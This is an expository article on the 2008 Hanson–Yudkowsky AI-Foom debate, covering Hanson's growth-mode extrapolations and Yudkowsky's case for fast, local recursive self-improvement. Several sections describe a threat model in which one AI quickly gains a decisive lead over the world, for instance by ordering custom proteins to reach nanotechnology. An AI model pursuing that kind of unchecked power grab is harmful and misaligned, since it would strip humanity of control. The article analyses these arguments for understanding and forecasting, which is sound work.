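# The Hanson–Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate and the Extrapolation of Economic Growth Modes

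## The exchange of 2008 and what was in dispute

The Hanson–Yudkowsky AI-Foom debate was about how suddenly machine intelligence might surpass everything else in the world, and how concentrated that advantage might be. It took place mostly in blog posts in November and December 2008. Robin Hanson, an economist, expected machine intelligence to transform the economy quickly, with gains spread across many firms and countries. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thought one AI would probably improve its own design so much within weeks or hours that nobody else could compete with it. "Foom" refers to this rapid self-improvement.

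### The two men and the record

Hanson was an associate professor at George Mason University and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to Reason, he had also worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and aims to make advanced AI safe. In 2008 both men wrote for Overcoming Bias, a blog about systematic errors in human thinking. According to Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias* page, it was a group blog until the site LessWrong was founded in 2009 and Yudkowsky moved there.

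The argument began in June 2008. Hanson had just published *Economics Of The Singularity* in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, where he described history as a series of abrupt transitions from one economic era to the next and suggested that machine intelligence could bring another. Yudkowsky answered on the blog on 23 June, calling his post a "down payment" on a fuller reply, and Hanson responded the same day. Both then went travelling, and Hanson reopened the subject on 12 November with a thought experiment about a company, UberTool, that plans to take over the world by improving its own tools. The two mostly took turns posting until well into December.

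Two other writers contributed guest posts on 22 November. Carl Shulman argued that the first project able to run simulated engineers cheaply could use them to improve the simulation and so widen its lead over its rivals. James Miller worried that the American and Chinese militaries might each find it in their own interest to take huge chances with safety, even if both preferred that everyone go slowly.

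Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person on 29 June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. (The LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* gives the date as Wednesday 30 June, but that Wednesday was the 29th.) Yudkowsky argued for the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs, and Hanson argued against it. Before the debate, 45 people in the audience supported the motion and 40 opposed it. Afterwards, 32 supported it and 33 opposed it, with many more undecided than before. Hanson considered this a win but immediately discounted it, saying that contrarians usually win such debates.

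*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which MIRI released free of charge, collects all of this material. Its roughly 730 pages contain the posts with the authors' own comments, a transcript of the Jane Street debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala and, at the end, Yudkowsky's later report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a more systematic statement of his case. The order is only roughly chronological. The June 2008 posts come after several from November, and a parody Hanson wrote in 2010, about a theory of cities so good that its owners conquer the world, appears among posts from December 2008. The book also misdates "AI Go Foom", Hanson's attempt to state Yudkowsky's argument, to 10 November, although the post opens by quoting something Hanson wrote on the 18th. The two men returned to the subject in posts from 2014 and 2017, which the LessWrong Wiki lists.

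### What "foom" means

The underlying idea predates both men's work on it. In a 1965 paper quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good called what would follow an "intelligence explosion". When Hanson wrote in 2008 as if the analysis were Yudkowsky's own, Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was giving him too much credit. He said that Good had suggested the idea, that numerous AI researchers believed something similar, and that he himself was "hardly its inventor".

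In a post of 1 December, Yudkowsky wrote that there will probably be a fast, local increase in capability at some point in the development of AI (Hanson and Yudkowsky, p. 235). By "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. By "foom" he meant an AI "way the hell smarter than anything else around", able to produce in a short time technology that would take humans decades. An artificial Einstein without hands would not qualify. He thought the technology would probably include molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, which the AI might reach by ordering custom proteins over the Internet with a 72-hour turnaround.

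The word "foom" combines the claims that the growth will be fast, that it will be local, and that it will come from the AI improving itself. One of these can be true without the others, and much of the debate is hard to follow unless the reader distinguishes them.

A bond, which Yudkowsky used as an example, illustrates how to measure the speed of growth. Suppose a bond costs $100 and pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three, which is linear growth. An owner who buys more bonds with the interest has $110, then $121, then $133.10. This growth is exponential because each gain is a fixed share of a growing sum. The simplest way to state its speed is the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. At 10% a year this is about 7.3 years, whatever the starting sum. In general, a quantity that starts at y₀ and has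 a doubling time T reaches y₀ × 2^(t/T) after a time t.

Exponential growth is therefore explosive only if the doubling time T is short. Hanson extrapolated from earlier jumps in the economy's growth rate and forecast that after the next such jump, the world economy would double every week to every month. Doubling every month means growing by a factor of 4,096 in a year. That is too fast to call gradual, but still far slower than what he took Yudkowsky to be predicting, for which he gave a doubling in an hour as an example. At that pace, an AI's abilities would grow about a thousandfold in ten hours.

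"Local" means confined to one AI or one project. The world economy could grow very fast, doubling every month, without a local takeover if many competitors shared in the growth. A local takeover could also be slow, with a single firm coming to own most of the world over several decades.

Self-improvement is separable from both speed and locality. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers without any group of them taking over the world. Yudkowsky did not count this as recursive self-improvement, a term he reserved for an AI that rewrites the algorithms with which it thinks. He complained about people who said that humanity was "already self-improving" and therefore already in the middle of a foom. Conversely, Hanson pointed out in 2011 that if one discovery about the design of minds were powerful enough, the AI that embodied it might jump to dominance in a single step,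 which would be fast and local without a loop of improvements.

Yudkowsky said that most of his critics attacked "fast" and that Hanson attacked "local". This division is a little too simple, because only a day earlier Hanson had written that the hardest thing to believe was how rapidly the AI was supposed to get smart. He explained that speed mattered to him because the predicted timescale was much shorter than the leads that teams have over each other and the time they need to react. If the second-best project is a year behind the best and the leader's rise takes a week, that rise ends before the rival's begins. If the rise takes five years, the rival goes through most of the same growth one year later, and the world ends up with at least two powerful projects. Whether the growth stays local therefore depends heavily on how long it takes compared with the leader's head start.

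### Common ground and the odds

On 18 November, in "Setting the Stage" (chapter 6 of Hanson and Yudkowsky), Hanson listed what he thought the two of them agreed on:

- Machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and was worth thinking about already.
- There were two feasible routes to it: writing the program directly, with a few big insights and many little ones, or emulating real human brains.
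- It would more likely than not arrive within a century, though progress up to then did not strongly point to the next few decades.
- Many people said silly things on the subject, and it was better to ignore them than to believe the opposite.
- Mathematics and deep insights, probability above all, could be powerful compared with trend fitting and crude analogies.
- Long historical trends were suggestive of the future, but not strongly so.
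- Some people should be working on how to make machine intelligence "friendly", which in Yudkowsky's usage is a matter of what the machine ultimately values and does, however powerful it is.

In his printed comment on the post, Yudkowsky disputes none of these points. Hanson's point about historical trends is a real concession, since such trends were a large part of his evidence.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how likely it was that a single hand-coded AI, one that people had programmed directly, would go suddenly and without warning "from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful". Hanson put the probability at less than 1% and understood Yudkowsky to put it at more than 10%.

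The second figure is Hanson's estimate of Yudkowsky's opinion, and it is only a lower bound. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky said there was very strong reason to expect a localized intelligence explosion, which suggests a probability well above 10%. Neither figure is tied to a date. Each also combines two questions, whether hand-coded AI will arrive before anything else has changed the world, and whether it will foom when it does. Hanson thought that he and Yudkowsky differed only "modestly" on the first question. A modest difference there cannot produce a tenfold gap, so most of the gap must come from the second.

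The practical disagreement was smaller than one would infer from the numbers. Hanson told the Jane Street audience that there was a chance Yudkowsky was right, that somebody ought to be working on it, and that Yudkowsky seemed a good candidate. He worried that a scenario so attractive to storytellers might draw attention away from likelier upheavals.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were both embarrassed that they still disagreed. A theorem of the mathematician Robert Aumann implies that two perfectly rational people must agree if they start from the same prior probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates. By that standard at least one of them was reasoning badly, and they spent a surprising share of the posts trying to find out where. The statistician Haggstrom (2013), in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, was less concerned, because nobody has shown which prior a rational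 person should start from, and two people with different priors can disagree indefinitely without either making a mistake.

### Why Hanson expected brain emulations first

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think as that brain does. Hanson expected emulation to arrive before hand-coded AI because its schedule looked shorter. For hand-coded AI, he took the visible progress at face value and accepted the opinion of most older AI researchers that success was many decades off. For emulation, he judged that reasonable projections of existing trends gave about two to six decades, though he called this a guess.

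The order matters because Hanson thought emulations would be subject to ordinary competition. He could not imagine many different ways of emulating a brain, so he expected rivals to be able to copy a successful method, and he expected enormous investment once news of a working emulation spread. He doubted that the leading project could be much more than a year ahead.

Yudkowsky replied that this was a different subject. He considered emulations part of the "modified-human family"; they were people in silicon, and a world full of them would be more of the same at a higher speed. Shulman's objection was more awkward for Hanson. He asked when hand-coded AI would arrive in Hanson's scenario, and whether emulated researchers who could do a hundred years of study in eight hours and then split into a million copies could write a superhuman AI within a month. If they could, emulation coming first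 would only postpone a foom, or might even bring it on sooner than unaided human programmers would. Hanson answered that his post had assumed emulation without other forms of machine intelligence, and that other scenarios would need other posts.

### Two ways to predict

Hanson's and Yudkowsky's odds reflected a disagreement about what counts as evidence for an event that has never happened. An outside view is a prediction based on the record of similar cases. For example, a student might estimate when she will finish her thesis from how long earlier students took, rather than from her own timetable. An inside view is a prediction based on the parts of the case itself, as when engineers plot the path of the first moon rocket before it launches.

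Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for problems like predicting when a thesis will be finished, where there are many similar cases and people are reliably too optimistic about their own. He thought it failed for things with new kinds of causes. For those he recommended what he called the weak inside view, which meant thinking through the causes at work and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions, where the evidence strongly favored one side. He was sure that technology would advance faster if engineers' minds ran a million times faster, but he would not say how much faster, or even that the growth would still be exponential.

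Hanson disliked this whole division. He held that every prediction uses some features of a thing and neglects the rest, and that the choice of features should depend on the purpose. A hammer's length and conductivity matter to someone in a lightning storm, while its texture and colour matter to someone decorating a wall, and neither pair is the "deep" one. To analyse the arrival of machine minds, he wanted to use concepts from growth economics, which thousands of researchers had tried out on real cases over decades. He complained that Yudkowsky relied on concepts of his own that few others had tested.

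Yudkowsky replied that deciding which events belong together still requires a theory of their causes. He wrote that to use one word, "singularity", for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". The objection is fair, and it applies equally to his own habit of grouping self-improving AI with the origin of life.

Yudkowsky's method also makes foom, as he defines it, hard to support. By his own account, the weak inside view can support "things should speed up here" but not a figure. Yet his definition specifies a speed-up within weeks or hours and a lead over the whole world. Getting from "faster" to "faster than anyone else can react" requires a further argument about how strongly each improvement feeds the next. Hanson's method does yield figures for the date of the next transition and the growth rate after it, provided that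 the arrival of machine intelligence is an event of the same kind as the arrival of farming and industry.

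## Hanson's argument from past changes in the growth rate

Hanson's forecast rests on a working paper that he began ten years before the debate, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998). In it, he described human history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, or "growth modes", each far faster than the one before. He then asked what the next mode would look like if the pattern continued. He revised the paper several times in 2000, and the main figures below come from the May 2000 version.

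### From population to world product

Nobody measured world product, the total value of what the world produces in a year, until the last century or two, so economists have to infer earlier values from population. Hanson used a series by the economist Brad De Long, who explains his method in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), Equitable Growth's reprint of his 1998 paper. De Long combined population estimates with "largely-Malthusian" estimates of income per person. "Malthusian" refers to the idea that for most of history extra food led to more people, not richer people, so incomes stayed near subsistence and output was roughly proportional to population.

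For dates before 10,000 BC, De Long had relied on forty-year-old speculations from a single source. Hanson replaced them with newer estimates of about ten thousand people in 2 million BC and about half a million in 750,000 BC. This gave him 54 data points. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, earlier studies of such long periods had used population, and Hanson's was the first to use output.

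### The formula and the fit

Hanson first tried adding exponentials together. In a sum, a slow-growing term can be the largest for a very long time, until a faster one overtakes it and the growth rate of the whole rises. Four terms fitted well, but one of them, which doubled every 58 years and dominated from 1730 to 1903, was hard to interpret. It seemed to be there only to smooth the change from farming to industry. He therefore tried a formula that lets each change be as sudden or as gradual as the data require:

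C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode's contribution, y is the new mode's, and C is world product. Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form. If a = 1, C is the sum of x and y. If a is very large, C is the larger of x and y, and growth switches to the new rate when y overtakes x. As a approaches zero, the change takes longer. Hanson read a value above 1 as a sign that the new mode replaced the old one, since farmers competed with hunters for land and labor, and a value below 1 as a sign that the modes helped each other, since better farming freed workers for industry.

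The growth rate of C follows from taking logarithms and differentiating. If x grows at the rate g_x and y at the rate g_y, then C grows at

g = (x^a · g_x + y^a · g_y) / (x^a + y^a)

This is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates. The weight moves from the old mode to the new one as y outgrows x, and a controls how quickly it moves.

Hanson's best fit had three modes. He added the growth of animal brains as a fourth for comparison, although it is not economic output.

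| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | roughly 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times |

The 6.3-year doubling time in the last line is the pace the economy would eventually reach. The world economy has never sustained that pace, and it was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. In the fitted model, the industrial revolution was only about half finished in 2000. The fitted value of a is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming but only 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. With those values, the weight on farming took about 2,400 years to rise from 10% to 90%, or fewer than three farming doublings. The same rise in the weight on industry takes about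 430 years, or nearly seventy industrial doublings.

Taken literally, the formula also implies that every later revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, but too small to notice, as Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. An industrial sector that had doubled every 6.3 years since then would have doubled more than 300,000 times, so it must have started as an absurdly small fraction of one person's output. A more sensible interpretation available to Hanson was that a new mode is impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, and that the formula describes only what happens after that.

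### A doubling time of two weeks

Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming that its speed-up would be similar to the earlier ones. Dividing 6.3 years by 246 gives a doubling time of 1.3 weeks, and dividing it by 144 gives 2.3 weeks. The speed-up from brains to hunting gives 2.1 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

The precision is largely an artifact of the model and data he used. Only two of the three figures come from the economic record, because the third depends on brain size rather than world product. In an earlier version of the paper, whose table survives in a mailing-list message titled *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, a mode that doubled every 1.4 million years was followed by one that doubled every 130,000 years, a speed-up of only about ten times. A tenfold speed-up would shorten a doubling time of 6.3 years to about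 seven months. The tenfold case disappeared when Hanson changed the two-million-year end of his data.

Hanson's own four-term sum also gives a much wider range, with doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years for the next mode. It fits the 54 points almost as well as the CES version, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%. When he first announced the work on a mailing list, in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he forecast a doubling time "between one month and four years". Econlib (2004) later quoted him as forecasting a doubling time of seven to sixteen days.

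The date of the change is even less certain. If each mode ends after multiplying world product by about as much as an earlier mode did, the next one should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings as brain growth did, it will end in 2072. Hanson also counted the doublings another way and got 2067, 2075 and 2120. He concluded that the change would probably come within a century.

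Hanson illustrated his argument with a transition that first noticeably affected growth in 2041. By 2047 the economy had grown by a larger factor than it had from 2 million BC to 2040. He assumed that this transition would be as gradual, relative to the new doubling time, as the industrial one. The weighted-average formula then gives about three years for the new mode's weight to rise from 10% to 90%. If the transition were as sharp by this measure as the one to farming, the rise would take about six weeks. So Hanson's method does not exclude a very abrupt change in the world's growth rate.

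### How the model has done since

Hanson tested the method by fitting both models to the data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century. World product grew by a factor of 37. The four-term sum predicted 35, and the CES model, which Hanson preferred, predicted only 22, mainly because it put the crossover to industry in about 2060 instead of 2020. The CES model still got nearly the same industrial doubling time, 6.4 years, and Hanson concluded that the method was better at growth rates than at dates. The test is easier than it looks, because by 2000 Hanson already knew what general shape of curve would fit.

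The years since 2000 are a cleaner test. At the 2020 crossover x equals y, so the two modes have equal weight and world growth should be halfway between farming's 0.08% a year and industry's 11%, or about 5.5%. By 2026 it should be about 5.7% and still rising. In July 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast world growth of 3.0% for the year, Quartz (2026) reported. War in the Middle East accounts for little of the gap. Xinhua's *IMF lowers global growth forecast for 2026 to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that the IMF would have forecast 3.4% without the conflict, the same as its estimate for 2025.

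The formula gives a growth rate of 3% for about 1920. The mismatch with actual growth extends beyond a single year. Roodman notes that world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas Hanson's fit implies growth by a factor of about 2.7. The four-term sum does better, since its final mode grows at about 4.6% a year, but that rate is still well above the IMF's figure.

Some of the difference may come from the measurements. De Long made one series that adjusts for the growing variety of goods and another that does not. Hanson used De Long's preferred series, which appears to include the adjustment, while AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses the series without it. But the adjustment would have to nearly double today's measured growth for the CES forecast to be right.

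This matters for the two-week figure because that figure is calculated from a doubling time of 6.3 years. If the industrial mode is instead today's growth of 3% a year, with a doubling time of about 23 years, then industry was only about 39 times faster than farming. Another speed-up of that size would bring the doubling time to seven months, and one as large as farming's would bring it to five weeks. The next mode would still be extraordinarily fast, but the past speed-ups would no longer show the agreement that made the forecast look precise.

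### Separate modes or one accelerating curve

Other researchers see a single curve in the same history, one that has been accelerating all along. The economist Michael Kremer gave the standard explanation in 1993. More people have more ideas, better ideas let the world feed more people, and those people have still more ideas. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a review by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, calls this the hyperbolic growth hypothesis. Roodman writes the simplest version as

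dy/dt = s · y^(1+B)

where y is world product and s and B are constants. With B = 0 this is ordinary exponential growth. With B above zero, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises the growth rate by nearly half, and the next doubling takes about a third less time. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, and y goes to infinity on a definite date.

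In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and got a doomsday of Friday, 13 November 2026. Roodman's version allows for random shocks and gives a median date of 2047 for the explosion. Nobody believes that output will be infinite, and Roodman treats the result as a sign of direction. Output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or the system might collapse if growth destroys something it depends on.

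Hanson compared his model with a hyperbola, which had an average error of 10%, against his model's 1.7%, and reached infinity in 2004. But his CES model has eight adjustable parameters (three starting levels, three growth rates and two values of a), while a simple hyperbola has three. Adding parameters nearly always produces a closer fit, whether or not they correspond to anything real. Roodman's model with random shocks also fits the data far better than the curve alone, and most of the historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions.

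The hyperbola also fits recent history poorly. It implies that growth should speed up, but growth per person in the United States has been very steady since 1820, averaging 1.7% a year. Roodman answers that economists have no equally simple theory of why growth should be constant, so these two steady centuries might be a temporary departure from the trend.

Commenters on the LessWrong post *Phase transitions and AGI* debated whether past growth came in separate modes or followed a smoother curve. A defender of separate modes pointed out that cities, smaller families and less authoritarian government all arrived with industry, which suggests a real break. A critic replied with estimates that British output grew by 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781 and by 2% a year from then to the early 1900s. At 0.6%, output doubles in a little over a century, far faster than the 909 years it took in the farming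 era. The defender conceded that the British figures favored a smoother curve. The critic also admitted that the slowdown since 1960 fits poorly with both hyperbolic growth and Hanson's model. He proposed refitting both models every hundred years to see which better predicts the next hundred, and guessed that Roodman's would win, but neither commenter had run the test.

Better statistical methods can only help so much with data this poor. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) describes all six long-run population datasets it considers as essentially "educated guess-work". De Long found most estimates close together, but one differs from the others by a factor of about eight around 5000 BC, almost exactly when farming takes over in Hanson's fit. Since researchers often borrow from the same few sources, agreement between estimates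 is weak evidence that they are correct.

Hanson has also looked for support in archaeology. In *Testing My Growth Model* he argued that if foraging was one long growth mode, there should have been no sudden revolution in human behavior 50,000 years ago, as many had supposed. He cited stone-pointed spears 200,000 years older than expected, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later villages. These finds count against such a revolution, but they don't favor Hanson's model over the hyperbola, which is also smooth. They are also hard to reconcile with his own fitted model. The post describes growth accelerating gradually from 100,000 to 5,000 years ago, while in the CES model farming replaces hunting within a few thousand years.

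### Whether the series extends to AI

Even a perfect fit to the past would not show that machine intelligence belongs in the series. Yudkowsky objected in 2008 that Hanson was extending a pattern past a change in its causes. His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers produce that trend, and its pace presumably depends partly on how fast they think. Extending the trend past the point where superhuman machines do the engineering assumes that the engineers' speed doesn't matter. He added that house prices had risen for a long time and then fallen, even without a change in the underlying causes.

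Yudkowsky's 2013 report took up the Lucas critique, a well-known version of this worry in economics. Robert Lucas argued that a statistical relationship observed under one government policy may not hold under another, because people change their behavior when the policy changes. The analogy is apt, but it shows only that a trend may not continue. It gives no reason to expect the new growth to be faster than Hanson forecast rather than slower. To argue that it would be faster, Yudkowsky needed his own theory of how minds improve things, which he called a theory of optimization.

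Yudkowsky sharpened the point by comparing two candidates for the next great invention: a series of drugs, each worth five IQ points, and a superintelligence that redesigns itself. He could believe that the drugs would reduce the economy's doubling time to something like seven years, but he could not see how one forecast, a doubling every month, could be right for both inventions. He wrote that one of the estimates was "way too slow" and the other "way too fast".

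Hanson answered that his estimate was unconditional, a forecast of the effect of the next big innovation made without knowing what it would be. He agreed that different innovations might lead to different growth rates, and noted that neither of them had claimed that full machine intelligence would come next. This position is consistent, but it makes the estimate much less informative about any particular innovation. A forecast that averages over drugs, brain emulations and self-improving AI can be reasonable before anyone knows which is coming and still be badly wrong about each. For self-improving AI specifically, the average is only a starting point, and we need some account of causes to adjust it.

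Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series stopped. Hanson gave a probability of 1/4 to 1/2 that it would not continue roughly as before, so a break would be "only one or two bits of surprise", no more surprising than one or two coin tosses coming up heads. Hanson and Yudkowsky were closer on this point than their tone suggests. Because Hanson thought the historical pattern could easily fail, his confidence that a sudden local takeover was less than 1% likely must have had other support.

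He found that support in the economics of innovation. In December 2008 he argued that anyone can invent a concept to explain a distant event, and that the only way to tell whether it is any good is to test it first on nearby cases where we know the answers, as growth economists had done. Yudkowsky replied that passing such a test proves less than it seems to, because several different concepts usually fit the same facts. Moore's law, for example, could describe computing power as a function of time, of money spent on research, or of the thinking that engineers put in. All three fit the past, but their predictions diverge once computers do the research. The dispute over hyperbolas illustrates his point, since people with much the same data still disagree about whether there were ever separate modes.

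He then asked which tested concepts could show what would have happened to Moore's law if, from 1970 on, computers had been able to run human-level researchers. Hanson pointed to his paper on economic growth with machine intelligence, which uses one of the simplest standard models. A passage from the paper that a reader quoted under *Testing My Growth Model* gives growth of 45% a year, or a doubling every 18 months. Yudkowsky objected that the paper made machine workers cheaper over time but never considered workers who think faster than humans. Hanson replied that simple models use one number for the total quantity of labor, which already combines how many workers there are with how fast they think. Yudkowsky doubted that the two were interchangeable, since nine women cannot have a baby in one month. Hanson granted that a model could treat the speed of researchers separately. His causal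 model gave a doubling time of 18 months, while his extrapolation gave two weeks. The causal model may leave out too much, but it does not independently support the faster figure.

Hanson always expected machine intelligence to make a large difference to growth. *Testing My Growth Model* repeats the forecast that within a century or so the economy will shift, over five years, to a mode in which it doubles at least once a month. But x, y and C are all world totals, so the formula would fit just as well if a single owner held all of y. Hanson expected the next jump to be worldwide because knowledge had spread between people during the rise of farming and industry, whereas it had not spread from humans to chimpanzees.

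## Yudkowsky's argument from recursive self-improvement

In June 2008 Yudkowsky told Hanson that he was "drawing the wrong graph". Hanson had plotted the size of the economy against time. Yudkowsky wanted to plot what a process produces against the optimization power that goes into it. He defined optimization power as the ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. For example, randomly rearranging a car's parts would almost never produce something that rolls, let alone something as good as the car, so whatever reliably produces cars has a lot of optimization power. He counted natural selection and human thought as processes with this power. He had no data for his graph and described himself as "eyeballing" a mental picture of it.

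### The level that stayed fixed

Yudkowsky argued that the processes that improve things have hardly improved themselves. A cat's anatomy is far more complicated than the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection that produced it, but cats have not changed that cycle. A few evolutionary innovations, including DNA and sex, did change it, and he pointed out that biologists organize the history of life around them.

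Yudkowsky saw the same arrangement in human history. Knowledge has grown at an accelerating rate because each discovery opens the way to others, but a scientist's brain has the same parts as the first farmer's. Although writing and the experimental method helped people think better, most of their thinking still depends on abilities built into the brain. Chimpanzees lack these abilities and would not get far if they were told to test their ideas by experiment.

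Yudkowsky reasoned that if a brain that never changes already produces roughly exponential growth in knowledge, an AI that could rewrite its own program, and so improve along with its knowledge, should produce a steeper curve. He compared this self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of spending it.

Yudkowsky did not think every such AI would take off. A weak one would be like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. In a comment that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he expected the curve to be "either flat (below a certain threshold) or FOOM (above that threshold)".

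### Cascades, cycles, insight and recursion

Yudkowsky's posts of November and December 2008 describe several ways for progress to jump without a jump in effort. One is a cascade, in which one improvement makes a different one possible. He guessed that our ancestors' skill at modeling each other's minds led to better models of themselves, that this helped language develop, and that language led to politics, which rewarded the cleverest people.

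A cycle is a cascade in which the same step repeats. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each fission set off 1.0006 others on average, and the reaction doubled about every two minutes. If the average had been 0.9994, the reaction would have died out.

An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole class of problems easier to solve. Yudkowsky imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add five to a number, then a separate ability to add six to odd numbers, and so on. A creature that understood addition would gain all of these abilities at once.

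Recursion happens when an AI's task is to redesign its own way of thinking. Programs that modify themselves are old, so Yudkowsky had to explain why they had not already led to an intelligence explosion. EURISKO, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat built around 1980, used rules of thumb to solve problems such as designing fleets for a war game. It also had rules for improving its rules, including the improvement rules themselves. It won the game's national tournament twice, but its self-improvement then stalled. Yudkowsky argued that EURISKO had full access to its own rules but lacked insight, so it could only search for better rules piecemeal.

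An optimizing compiler, which translates programs into faster machine code, fails for a simpler reason. Running it on its own source code yields a faster compiler that produces the same output, so a second pass gains nothing.

Both explanations are plausible, but they make it harder to use the theory for prediction. Yudkowsky had no way to measure insight, so although he could explain afterwards why EURISKO had stalled, he could not say how much insight the next program would need.

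### The threshold, with numbers

In one example, Yudkowsky imagined chip designers who run on the chips they design. Suppose, for illustration, that the first doubling of chip speed takes two years and each later doubling needs r times as much thinking as the one before. The designers think twice as fast after each doubling, so each doubling takes r/2 times as long as the last.

| Assumption | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Eventually |
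|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 2 years | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | endless doublings within 4 years |
| r = 1.9 | 2 years | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 | endless doublings within 40 years |
| r = 2 | 2 years | 2 | 2 | 2 | steady exponential growth |
| r = 3 | 2 years | 3 | 4.5 | 6.75 | ever slower growth |
| r = 1, with one year of experiments per doubling | 2 years | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.125 | never less than 1 year |

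For any r below 2, the total time for endless doublings is 4/(2 − r) years. Physical limits would stop actual chips from doubling forever, but the threshold at r = 2 is real. Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely that diminishing returns would be exactly strong enough to keep growth at a pace that people could follow. He called that narrow possibility the "soft takeoff keyhole".

The keyhole is wider than Yudkowsky suggested. At r = 1.9, the designers are above the threshold and growth accelerates, but the tenth doubling still takes more than a year. Growth that starts on a human timescale, because humans make the first improvements, can stay there for decades if r is only slightly below 2. Yudkowsky's argument supports an eventual split between slowing and accelerating growth, but a timescale of weeks or hours also requires r to be well below 2.

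In the last row of the table, half of the first two years goes to experiments that take the same time however fast the designers think. Even with r = 1, these experiments eventually take up almost all the time. Foom therefore also requires that very little of the work has to wait for physical processes.

### Hanson's test against history

Hanson answered Yudkowsky's June post by drawing predictions from it. If changes to the process that produces improvements matter most, he reasoned, growth should have jumped most with natural selection and human culture, less with cells and sex and later with writing and science, and least with other innovations.

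Hanson did not find this pattern in the fossil record. One list gives five main dramatic events, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago. Perhaps two were changes of the second rank, such as sex, and none were of the first. Human culture is barely noticeable beside them. Hanson acknowledged that the record is too poor for anyone to expect a close match.

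The evidence about humans is better, and it also counts against Yudkowsky's theory. The arrival of humans, farming and industry changed growth rates by similar factors, but his theory implied that the first change should be much larger than the other two. Writing appeared around the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for farmers. Hanson thought it more likely that people had finally learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. As for industry, scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without much effect. Hanson guessed that industry depended on networks of specialists, which needed a large and dense economy.

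Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had read too much into the post, and that he had not been thinking of farming when he wrote it. He could still fit farming into his account, because it fed a hundred times as many brains in some places and produced surpluses that supported specialists. His main objection was to measuring progress by population or output. For example, a new kind of wolf might use 10% more energy and hunt 20% better. If the supply of prey is fixed, the new wolves replace the old ones and the number of wolves falls, even though the design has improved. He would judge the effect of sex on evolution by how quickly new adaptations replace old ones and how much genetic complexity a species can maintain.

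The wolf example is good, but Yudkowsky measured neither quantity, so his ranking of innovations had no historical support. Hanson asked why anyone should worry that a future change of this kind would cause a speed-up if past ones had no visible connection with past speed-ups. He granted that such changes are probably stronger, other things being equal, but added that an AI that can rewrite itself may not have the wisdom to do it usefully. This is close to Yudkowsky's own account of EURISKO.

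### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky's 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restated the question in terms closer to Hanson's. He wrote that the answer depends on the return on cognitive reinvestment. A mind can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which then let it do more thinking. If each round yields more than the last, growth accelerates. He proposed that each side write down its possible return curves and state which of them historical evidence had ruled out.

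Part of Yudkowsky's evidence came from human evolution. He had already used it in 2008 against people who feared that each step of self-improvement would need exponentially more work. He said natural selection had put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors' brains and had not needed exponentially more time for each step. Brains also kept getting larger over millions of years, to three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, even though they use a lot of energy. That would be strange if extra brain size had quickly stopped being useful.

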